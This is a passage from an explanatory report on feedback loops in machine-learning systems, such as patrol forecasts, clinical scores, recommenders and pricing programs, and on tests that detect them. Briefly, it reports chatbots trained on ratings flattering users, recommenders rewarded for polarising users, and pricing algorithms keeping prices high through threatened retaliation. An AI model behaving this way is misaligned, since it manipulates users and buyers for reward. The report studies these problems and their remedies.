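In all eight cases, the objective does not include the harm. Even when a clinical score predicts survival, its AUC measures how well the score ranks patients rather than how many survive.

| Case | Objective | Met? | What feeds back | Who bears the harm | How fast | Reverses on withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol forecasts | Predict recorded crime | In models of the loop, but poorly in Plainfield | Which incidents police record | Over-policed and under-protected areas | Months to years, in simulations | Patrols can move, but old records remain |
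| Clinical scores | Rank patients by risk | Yes, AUC can even rise | The outcome itself | Patients who lose a useful treatment | From the first patients affected | Care can change back, but deaths are final |
| Restaurant recommenders | Predict the next visit | Yes, on past data | Visits the app caused | Little-known venues, segregated residents | Months to years, in simulations | Unknown, and closed venues may not reopen |
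| Social media feeds | Engagement | Yes | Reactions, follows and perhaps new posts | Users and public debate | Seven weeks for follows | Largely not, in the experiment on X |
| Recommenders that change users | Clicks, now or later | Yes, in simulations | Users' tastes and who stays | Users | Tens to hundreds of recommendations, in simulations | Unknown |
| Chatbots trained on ratings | Approval | Yes, in OpenAI's A/B test | Ratings and users' beliefs | Users and people close to them | One round of training | The model does, but its effects on users may last |
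| Pricing programs | Profit | Yes, in simulations and probably at petrol stations | Rivals' prices | Buyers | Hundreds to millions of pricing periods | Probably, if sellers compete again |
| Language models trained on model output | Predict the next token | On generated text, less so on human text | The training text | People who need rare material | A few generations, if generated text replaces human text | Yes, if developers kept the human text |

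Most entries in the last column are inferences from how each loop works. Only two are based on actual withdrawals, when researchers switched off X's algorithm for some users and when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o. A company can withdraw software within a day, but arrest records, follows and published text remain and can shape the next system.

### Where each loop closes

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the system that a decision affects. In the sequence it describes, a person enters the system, which observes some of the person's characteristics, makes a prediction and acts on it. An outcome follows, and the record may become training data. The decision can feed back into this sequence at five points.

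| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Examples from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People with unusual tastes leave a recommender |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A feed shifts someone's interests, or a chatbot strengthens a false belief |
| Feature | What the system observes about a person | Recommendations fill a user's history of clicks or visits |
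| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | Police record incidents where the forecast sent them |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A patient dies after losing a treatment |

Several types of loop can operate at once. A patrol forecast affects which incidents police record, but it may also create an individual loop by deterring crime. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically to get a better decision, as when loan applicants game their scores.

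They count an outcome loop as closed only if someone reuses the outcome, for instance to retrain or test the model. By that definition, a hospital that installs the radiotherapy model and never evaluates it again has a harmful model but no feedback loop. The loop closes if the hospital calculates the new AUC and keeps the model because of it.

Pricing programs and language models fit the scheme badly. A pricing program doesn't make decisions about people, and the rival that responds to it may be another learning algorithm with its own loop. In the ML model loop, decisions determine which real cases enter the data, whereas a language model generates the new data itself. Social media creators are also hard to place, because they change what they post in response to decisions about other people's feeds. Pagan and colleagues checked their scheme against 24 papers, many of them about fairness,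 and said that others could extend it. Baumann (2025) notes that his thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which includes the classification, mainly covers decision-making and recommender systems.

The same recommender can produce very different results depending on the type of feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups under three types of loop. All three loops stabilized, but only the feature loop led to a good result. In that loop, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, and the feedback corrected the error. In another, users left if they didn't receive a recommendation, and the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In the third, an outcome loop, recommendations changed how likely users were to click, and the model's estimates moved away from users' real interest and stayed wrong.

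### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss function's curvature γ is the minimum sharpness with which it bends upwards around the best fit, and its smoothness β limits how fast its slope can change as the data or parameters change. For retraining to settle, ε must be below γ/β. This ratio is 1 for the squared error in the bank's forecast, which is why retraining settled with a coefficient of 0.5 and diverged with 1.2.

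Some loops settle without meeting the condition, but then the theorem gives no guarantee. The loss functions of neural networks generally lack the required curvature. Data from other sources can help, as Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, showed. If a share α of the data never responds to the model, the condition relaxes to

ε < γ/((1 − α)β)

If a fifth of the borrowers in the runaway example ignored the forecast and always defaulted at the original rate of 10 in a thousand, the overall coefficient would fall from 1.2 to 0.96. Retraining would then settle, but at 250 defaults in a thousand, 25 times the rate without a forecast.

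Treatment cutoffs violate the 2020 condition, because a tiny change in a forecast can switch a treatment on or off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students just below a cutoff get extra help and their chance of graduating jumps. With such jumps, a single stable model may not exist. Farina and Perdomo proved that a system can instead be approximately stable, however people respond, if it picks at random among the models that a "no regret" learner has produced. "No regret" means that the learner's average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Several standard methods have this property when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The result also holds when several learners shape the same data, or when the data depend on the whole history of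 deployed models.

The hypothetical hospital warning that kept switching on and off shows that this kind of stability guarantees little. Suppose the hospital retrains on all its past records, weighting each period equally, instead of on only the latest. The forecasts run 40, 30, 33.3, 30 and 32 per cent, and gradually close in on the 30 per cent threshold. Deaths still alternate between 20 and 40 per cent because the forecast keeps crossing the threshold. In the long run, hardly any fixed forecast would fit the records better, yet an average of 30 per cent of patients die, compared with 20 per cent if staff always gave the extra care.

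Shrinking errors do not prove that a feedback loop is safe. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives conditions under which a loop drives a model's errors towards zero, and others under which it keeps widening their spread. The paper mentions a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. If buyers follow such a model closely, its estimates can become accurate whether or not the prices are sensible.

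### What a retrained model comes to rely on

Retraining can also weaken a model's influence on its own predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that have two parts:

average outcome = αf* + βh

Here h is the deployed model's prediction, f* is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and α and β are the strengths of the two parts. Each retraining adds the stable signal again, while the first model's mistakes persist only through the feedback. If engineers rescale the predictions to the same overall size after each round, the model's ranking of items comes to match the ranking by f*, even when the feedback is much stronger than the signal. A penalty on large predictions can have the same effect.

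After each round, the remaining gap is at most β/(α + β) times its previous size. If 90 per cent of the response comes from the platform's ranking and 10 per cent from quality, this ratio is 0.9, and the gap halves about every seven rounds.

This is the most encouraging of the 2026 results, but a stable signal isn't necessarily a good one. It could be a lasting taste for insults, or one district's greater readiness to call the police. The ranking can also be wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose one video has a stable signal of 3 and a feedback strength of 0.2, and another has a signal of 2 and a strength of 0.6. Ordinary retraining settles at 3/(1 − 0.2) = 3.75 for the first and 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 for the second, so the video with the weaker stable signal ranks higher.

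The theorem also requires every kind of item to keep appearing in the data. This assumption fails for restaurants that nobody visits and patients who never receive ECMO, and their respective feedback loops harm them most.

For language models, human text is the stable signal. If each model trains on half human text and half text from its predecessor, the first model's errors halve every round. Keeping all the old generated text slows this correction. If each round adds equal amounts of human and generated text, the total number of rounds must eventually quadruple to halve the error. If only a tenth of each addition is human text, the total must grow about a thousandfold. Hardt assumes unlimited data, so this calculation omits the chance losses that remove rare words. Accumulating data protects against those losses but makes correction slower.

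### Separating the system's effects from outside change

Hardt also shows how to measure a loop's strength from two successive updates. In the version of the bank example that settles, the first three forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5. The increases are 5 and 2.5, and their ratio, 0.5, is the feedback strength. The bank can then calculate that there would be 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 defaults without any forecast, even though every current borrower faces one. This works only while the forecasts are still changing, because once they settle there are no increases to compare.

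It also assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose a recession adds 2 defaults before the third forecast, raising that forecast to 19.5. The forecasts now increase by 5 and then 4.5, so the bank would estimate a feedback strength of 0.9 and only 6 defaults without a forecast. The true figures are 0.5 and 12, so the recession would lead the bank to overestimate how many defaults its own model causes.

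Lee and Zrnic include both kinds of change in one model but assume the share of each instead of estimating it from records. They found that retraining handles slow outside drift but does badly when the drift is fast and unpredictable. In a simulation based on credit records, a larger share of unresponsive borrowers helped retraining stay close to the stable point if those borrowers stayed the same, but pushed it further away if they changed at random every round.

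### By-product or reward

The choice of remedy depends most on whether training gives the learner credit for the better score that the harmful change brings. If it doesn't, the change is a by-product, even if it makes the system look more accurate.

Patrol forecasts, clinical scores, restaurant recommenders and language models trained on generated text mostly cause harm as a by-product. PredPol's method, for example, fits crime rates to past incidents and gives no extra weight to forecasts that officers will later confirm. Better data or a better-specified prediction can therefore help without having to counter an incentive to keep the loop going. Ensign and colleagues' filter and fresh human text both improve the data. To improve the prediction, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could predict default separately for each interest rate, so that the model would not attribute the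 effect of a high rate to the borrower.

The system is rewarded for the change it causes in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where polarised users click more, and in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where the threat of retaliation keeps a rival's price high. More data or a more capable learner could make these problems worse. The remedy has to remove this gain, by changing the reward or by giving no credit for later effects, as MONA does.

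Chatbots and social media feeds are mixed cases. A flattering answer or an angry post can be rewarded at once, so even a system that optimises only for immediate reward would favour both. Later effects, such as a strained friendship or a change in whom a user follows, may be by-products.

Researchers also disagree about how much the harmful behaviour helps a system meet its objective. Experiments by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues differ on whether toxic or hostile posts raise engagement, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that flattery raises ratings only up to a point. In pricing, researchers dispute whether a high price is profitable, because rivals would punish a cut, or is a mistake that loses the seller money.

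Choosing between models can also turn a by-product into a reward. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did this automatically, and a hospital would do it manually if it chose between treatment rules by AUC. Training would not have rewarded any of the models for a death, but the hospital's choice would favor rules under which more of the patients with the worst forecasts died.

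## Which tests detect a harmful loop

Detecting a feedback loop means finding out what would have happened if the system's outputs had been different. An offline test changes nothing in the world, a simulation changes the outputs in an imitation of the world, and an experiment changes what real people receive. Each method in this sequence can detect more kinds of loop than the one before, but usually costs more and puts more people at risk.

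### Why past data cannot reveal a loop

In the bank example, 10 borrowers in a thousand defaulted before the bank used any forecasts. Those records would be the same whether acting on a forecast adds 0, 0.5 or 1.2 defaults per predicted default, so a forecast of 10 is correct on average in an offline test in all three cases. Once the bank acts on that forecast, 10, 15 or 22 borrowers in a thousand default, respectively.

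Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves a general version of this for models of the form

outcome = μ(history) + β × action + noise

where the action is whatever somebody does because of the forecast, and β is its effect. Nobody acted on the forecast in the past data, so the action is always zero and every value of β fits equally well. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help.

Offline tests still catch models that are inaccurate for reasons unrelated to feedback. Schmitt also proves that if outcomes barely respond to the actions, or the actions are small, the error after deployment must stay close to the offline error. An offline test may therefore be enough for a model that controls little money, even a complicated one, but may not be enough for a simple model that controls a lot. Evidence that the response is small has to come from outside the offline test.

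Accuracy alone is a poor way to find a loop's effects in data from after deployment. A self-fulfilling loop can raise accuracy, just as the AUC rose when patients lost a useful treatment, and a successful warning system can lower it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard alarm that goes off when a model's error rises. It missed the simulated loops in every scenario because they did not raise the error and sometimes reduced it. Another alarm, which looks for changes in the incoming data, detected all but the weakest loops, but it can't distinguish changes the model caused from other changes.

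### Simulating the loop before deployment

In a closed-loop simulation, the system's outputs alter the data it later receives. In their restaurant study, Weng and colleagues also ran an out-of-loop control, in which they trained each recommender only once, to isolate the effect of retraining.

Comparing a retrained model with one trained only once does not isolate the effect of deployment. In the bank example, a forecast trained once leads to 15 defaults and a retrained one eventually leads to 20, so the comparison measures the 5 defaults that retraining added. It misses the 5 that the first forecast caused, which can be measured only by adding a third run with no forecast.

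Simulations cost little and put nobody at risk, but they include only the responses their designers thought of. Lum and Isaac, for example, had to assume how much extra crime officers would record. Running a simulation with a range of assumptions is often more informative than running it with only the most likely one. The bank would learn that the result depends mainly on how strongly its forecasts affect defaults, so it should measure that effect first.

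### Checking for incentives

A simulation shows what a system does, whereas a causal influence diagram helps designers work out what it could gain by influencing something. They draw the system's decision, its reward and the things that decision might affect, and connect them with arrows from cause to effect. The system can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward.

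If a recommender's reward is today's click, the diagram has an arrow from today's recommendation to the user's interests tomorrow, but none from those interests to today's click. The recommender may change the user's interests, but doing so doesn't increase its reward. If the company instead rewards clicks over a month, tomorrow's interests affect the reward, which completes the path from recommendation to interests to reward. The diagram also has to include any later choice between recommenders, because that choice can complete the path too.

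Analyzing a causal diagram takes little work and no data, and it can show which arrow to remove. It does not show how much the system would gain from acting on an incentive, or whether training would lead it to do so. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests show whether a training method picks up an incentive that is known to exist. Neither method detects harm that occurs as a by-product. For example, a model that forecasts where police should patrol gains nothing in training from skewed crime records, so it could pass both checks and still skew them.

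### Adding noise to live predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed a test for systems already in use. In its example, a search engine uses a model to predict whether a result is news, and the model has learned that news gets more clicks. If the engine promotes results that the model rates as news, those results get more clicks, which raises their ratings further.

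Engineers could look for this loop by turning off the promotion, but in a large company many models use each other's outputs, so nobody can list every route by which a prediction might affect later ones. Turning off the whole model could also break other software that depends on it. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, then check whether later predictions depend on those numbers. Trends and outside events have no systematic connection with the random numbers, so if later predictions depend on them, the earlier predictions must be affecting the data the model receives.

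In the simplest version, the strength of the feedback is

β = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise)

Suppose the bank forecasts defaults separately for each of 400 similar districts, starting at 10 per thousand in each. It then adds 1 to the forecast in a randomly chosen half and subtracts 1 in the rest. Each additional predicted default causes half a real one, and a recession adds 2 defaults per thousand in every district.

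| Noise | Forecast used | Defaults that follow | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 11 | 10 + 5.5 + 2 | 17.5 |
| −1 | 9 | 10 + 4.5 + 2 | 16.5 |

The forecasts differed by 2 and the next ones by 1, so the feedback strength is 0.5. The recession raised both groups equally, so its effect cancels out. Comparing successive forecasts without noise, as in Hardt's method, would have mixed the recession's effect with the bank's own.

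Real districts would also differ by chance. If s is the standard deviation of the next forecasts, σ that of the noise and n the number of districts, the standard error of the estimate is about

s / (σ√n)

With s = 3, σ = 1 and n = 400, the standard error is 0.15, so a true strength of 0.5 would be easy to detect. Halving the noise doubles the standard error to 0.3, and the bank would need 1,600 districts to bring it back to 0.15. Wager and colleagues improve the precision by first predicting each new forecast from the old one. If the old forecasts explain three-quarters of the variation in the new ones, the standard error halves.

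This test deliberately makes the system's predictions slightly wrong. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that adding more noise measures feedback better but makes the predictions worse. A little noise in search rankings probably harms nobody, but in the bank example, the bank would charge some borrowers more by chance.

Wager and colleagues tested the method on records from a working search engine model, which the company was about to connect more closely to other models. They added artificial feedback to the records using about half a dozen rules. The method recovered the approximate shape of this feedback, even though the rules broke one of the method's assumptions. This shows that the method can work on realistic data, but they did not look for a natural loop in a live system.

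The test would miss some loops. Small noise reveals only how the world responds to small changes, so it wouldn't reveal a treatment threshold unless some patients' scores were already close to it. The basic method also assumes that noise in one prediction affects only later predictions for the same item. If promoting one restaurant takes customers from another, or a shared model spreads the effect across all items, the estimate can be wrong. Even an accurate estimate of a loop's strength doesn't show whether the loop does harm.

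### Newer tests for changes the model caused

Gower-Winter and colleagues devised a test that replaces some of a model's predictions with a fixed pattern, such as a checkerboard. For example, a lender could divide applicants into income bands, approve alternate bands for a while and then switch to approving the others. If approval attracts similar applicants, each band's share of applications should rise only while the lender is approving it. Outside changes are unlikely to follow the same timetable.

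The test detected strong loops reliably in simulated data but often missed weak ones when the periods between swaps were short. In runs without a loop, it raised false alarms up to 20 per cent of the time, despite a significance threshold of 1 per cent. It also failed on a set of credit card records in which 0.172 per cent of cases belonged to the rarer class.

Detection also depends on timing. It became harder when an ordinary model handled more of the cases alongside the checkerboard, because that model pushed the data towards a stable point. Once the data reach that point, they stop changing and there is no drift to detect. This kind of test may therefore miss the loop if a company runs it only after the system looks settled.

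Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, move the test to before the model exists. While collecting the first data, evaluators assign one of two predictions to each case by the toss of a coin, let people act on it, and compare the outcomes. If the outcomes differ, the predictions affect them. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

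where a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions. If a "high risk" label raises defaults from 10 to 15 in a thousand, N is about 3,800. That is an optimistic minimum, because with this many borrowers the difference would reach statistical significance only about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the bank would need about twice as many.

The method also assumes that a prediction has the same kind of effect on everyone. If a label harmed some people and helped as many others, the averages could match and the test would miss both effects. Random predictions are also hard to defend when the stakes are high. For example, a hospital could not randomly choose which patients to treat as dying.

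### Why short experiments mislead

A/B tests can measure effects on real people without a theory of how they respond. But most such tests are short, and people take time to adapt.

Advertising is a simple example. Suppose a website shows half of its users four advertisements per page instead of two, and that everyone at first clicks on 5 per cent of them. The group with more advertisements clicks 0.20 times per page, twice as often as the other group. After three months of this, the same group has learned to ignore advertisements and clicks on only 3 per cent, or 0.12 times per page. A one-week test would have promised a gain of 100 per cent, but the lasting gain is 20 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

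The site can then measure the learning itself by showing both groups the same two advertisements per page. If one group still clicks on 3 per cent of advertisements and the other on 5, the gap must come from the users' different histories rather than the pages. The site has to measure this quickly, before people unlearn the habit. It also has to check whether annoyed users have left, because the groups would then no longer be a fair comparison.

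A long-term holdout measures slow effects more directly. A company withholds a change from a randomly chosen group for months while everyone else gets it. In the YouTube experiment on more varied recommendations, the benefit was still growing after four months, so a test of a week or two would have understated it.

To detect harm, an experiment has to measure something outside the objective, such as whether users later regret following a model's advice. Running a test for longer doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update largely did.

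### When the two groups affect each other

A holdout shows the full effect of a loop only if the loop does not affect the held-out group. Often it does, because the same model is trained on data from both groups. For example, a bank might set interest rates for a random group of borrowers without using its model's forecast, but still retrain that model on data from all borrowers.

| Design | Defaults with forecast | Defaults in holdout | Measured effect |
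|---|---|---|---|
| One round only | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Long run, half held out, shared model | 16.7 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Long run, a tenth held out, shared model | 19.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Long run, holdout data kept out of training | 20 | 10 | 10 |

At full deployment, the loop adds 10 defaults. When half of the borrowers are held out, their low default rate lowers the shared forecast, which reduces defaults among the other borrowers. The experiment therefore weakens the loop it is meant to measure. A smaller holdout weakens the loop less but gives a less precise estimate.

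Sharing training data can also hide a difference between two recommenders in a test. If one shows users unfamiliar items and the other doesn't, but both train on all the clicks, the second benefits from data that only the first collects. The two may then score equally well, and the company may keep the second and lose the source of new data. Training each version only on its own group's data avoids this, but leaves each with less data.

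Users can also affect each other without sharing a model. Suppose two equal groups of diners compete for 100 restaurant tables, and a new app helps one group book faster. That group gets 60 tables and the other gets 40, so the app appears to add 20 bookings, but there would still be only 100 tables if everyone had the app. The same problem arises when creators change what they post for everybody, or when one seller's prices affect another's.

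The usual remedy is to randomise whole cities, schools or markets instead of individuals. A company's 10 million users may live in only 50 cities, so the estimate becomes much less precise. A platform where everybody can see everybody else's posts may have no separate groups to randomise.

### Why switching a system off is a different test

Many experiments take a system away from people who already use it. The experiment on X suggested that removing a system can have much less effect than introducing it did.

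The two tests give the same answer only if the world returns to its earlier state when the system stops. To measure the effect of introducing a system, a company would need to withhold it from new users when they join, or from a random group chosen before launch. Once everyone has used the system for years, no such group exists, and an experiment on newcomers may not show how the system affected people who joined earlier.

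### The dispute over TikTok's holdout

Holdouts raise an ethical problem when the company withholds a protection. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it from flooding users with potentially harmful videos. It left 10 per cent of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). The account comes from a confidential company document that Bloomberg reported on in August 2026.

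A 16-year-old boy from New York in that group died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of being selected. TikTok later reviewed 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break the platform's rules, and that almost 10 per cent did break them. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the reason given in the document for the holdout, "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics.

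A holdout is useful because a well-intentioned safety feature may not work. TikTok needed some comparison to learn how much the change reduced harmful viewing, and everyone had the old version before the launch. Even the two senators who condemned the test accepted in their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that testing for effectiveness is common practice. They objected that the company seemed preoccupied with engagement, that the holdout group included minors, and that TikTok had announced the new protection without disclosing that it was withholding it from some users. They also asked for the full results, including how well the feature had worked.

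Comparing the two groups' results could show whether the feature reduced exposure to such videos, which one person's history can't show.

The size of the holdout is hard to justify by the need to measure engagement. If half of all users open the app on a given day, holding out 1.5 million people would already give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting an effect on rare and serious harms would take far more people, but then the company should measure those harms and have a rule for stopping early if they appear. It could also exclude minors and end the test as soon as it had an answer.

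New York's attorney general added allegations about the holdout to an existing lawsuit. In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that some users in its tests keep the original version but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

The lawsuit also alleges that in 2023, thousands of users who chose to reset their recommendations received a version of the tool that did nothing. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that a product manager had objected, writing that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to provide transparency and control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features. A placebo can separate a tool's real effect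 from the effect of users' expectations. But this test is harder to defend because these users had asked for protection and, if the allegation is true, believed they had it, so they had less reason to protect themselves in some other way.

### Audits from outside the company

Outsiders can run some experiments without a platform's cooperation. A browser extension can record a volunteer's feed or change its order, as in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on hostile posts. Researchers can then measure how real people respond, and the volunteers can give informed consent. But an extension changes the feeds of only a few people, so it can't show how creators would respond if the whole platform changed. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

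Scripted accounts test the other half of the loop, the effect of a user's behavior on the feed. A researcher creates pairs of accounts that follow the same people and behave identically, except that one in each pair replies to posts that its script classifies as provoking anger. If the replying accounts' feeds later contain more of these posts than their partners' feeds, the replies must have caused the difference, provided there are enough pairs to rule out chance. This would supply the causal test missing from Epstein and colleagues' study of replies on X. Scripted accounts expose no users to extra risk, though platforms may detect and remove them. Because they have no opinions or feelings, they cannot show how the feed changes those of users.

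The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their recommender systems, and to pay for independent audits. The Act largely leaves the choice of tests to the platforms, so an assessment need not include an experiment that could detect a feedback loop.

The Act also lets approved researchers request platform data. Ordinary logs may not reveal the effects of a system's actions if nothing varied those actions independently of everything else, for the reason given in Schmitt's proof. Records of A/B tests that a platform has already run would be more useful, because the random assignment has already been done and no more users need to be exposed.

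### Testing forecasts that move markets

Financial forecasts have the same problem, and the model that does best in offline tests can do worst in use. If many traders buy because a model predicts a rise, their purchases push up the price and eliminate the gain they expected. Schmitt notes that published trading signals tend to lose predictive power once they are widely known, and that many funds with similar strategies lost money at the same time in August 2007.

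In Schmitt's example, a signal H predicts the return perfectly apart from random noise. One model forecasts the full signal and a cautious one forecasts a quarter of it. When traders act on a forecast, the return falls by 1.35α times the forecast, where α measures how widely they have adopted the model. The table shows the average squared error for several values of α.

| Adoption, α | Full forecast | Cautious forecast |
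|---|---|---|
| 0 (offline test) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

Someone relying on an offline test would choose the full forecast, because its error is less than a third of the cautious forecast's. Once adoption passes about 0.44, the full forecast does worse than the cautious one, and at full adoption its error is about five times as large.

Schmitt proposes that anyone publishing a test of such models should report how sensitive the results are to feedback as well as how accurate the forecasts were. One way is to plot a "crowding curve", which shows performance at each level of adoption, like the columns in the table. The curve requires an estimate of how prices respond to trades, which traders can get by randomising the size or timing of some orders or by introducing a model in stages. Schmitt proves that if the response is linear and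 the forecasts look only a short way ahead, traders can estimate the error after deployment to any desired precision by randomising enough trades.

The proposal is theoretical, and its figures come from formulas instead of market data. Real prices usually respond less than proportionally to large orders, which would bias a linear estimate. The proposal also focuses on forecast error, so it is best suited to loops that make forecasts fail. It could miss a forecast that causes the crash it predicts, because that forecast could score very well on a crowding curve.

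### Matching the method to the loop

The table shows which kinds of change each method can detect. "Records" means the system changes which cases or actions appear in its data, as patrols do, and "outcomes" means it changes results, as treatment decisions do.

| Method | Records | Outcomes | Users' tastes or beliefs | Rivals or creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | No | No | No | No |
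| Accuracy after deployment | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Closed-loop simulation | If modelled | If modelled | If modelled | If modelled |
| Causal diagrams and unit tests | Incentives only | Incentives only | Incentives only | Incentives only |
| Noise injection | If effects stay with the same item | If they change later predictions | If they change later predictions | Rarely |
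| Random predictions before training | No | Yes, with enough cases | No | No |
| Short A/B test | Only with separate training data | Fast effects | Fast effects | No |
| Long-term holdout | Only with separate training data | Yes | Yes, if the group never had the system | Only if whole markets are randomised |
| Browser extensions | No | No | Yes, in volunteers | No |
| Scripted accounts | Yes, in each account's own feed | No | No | No |
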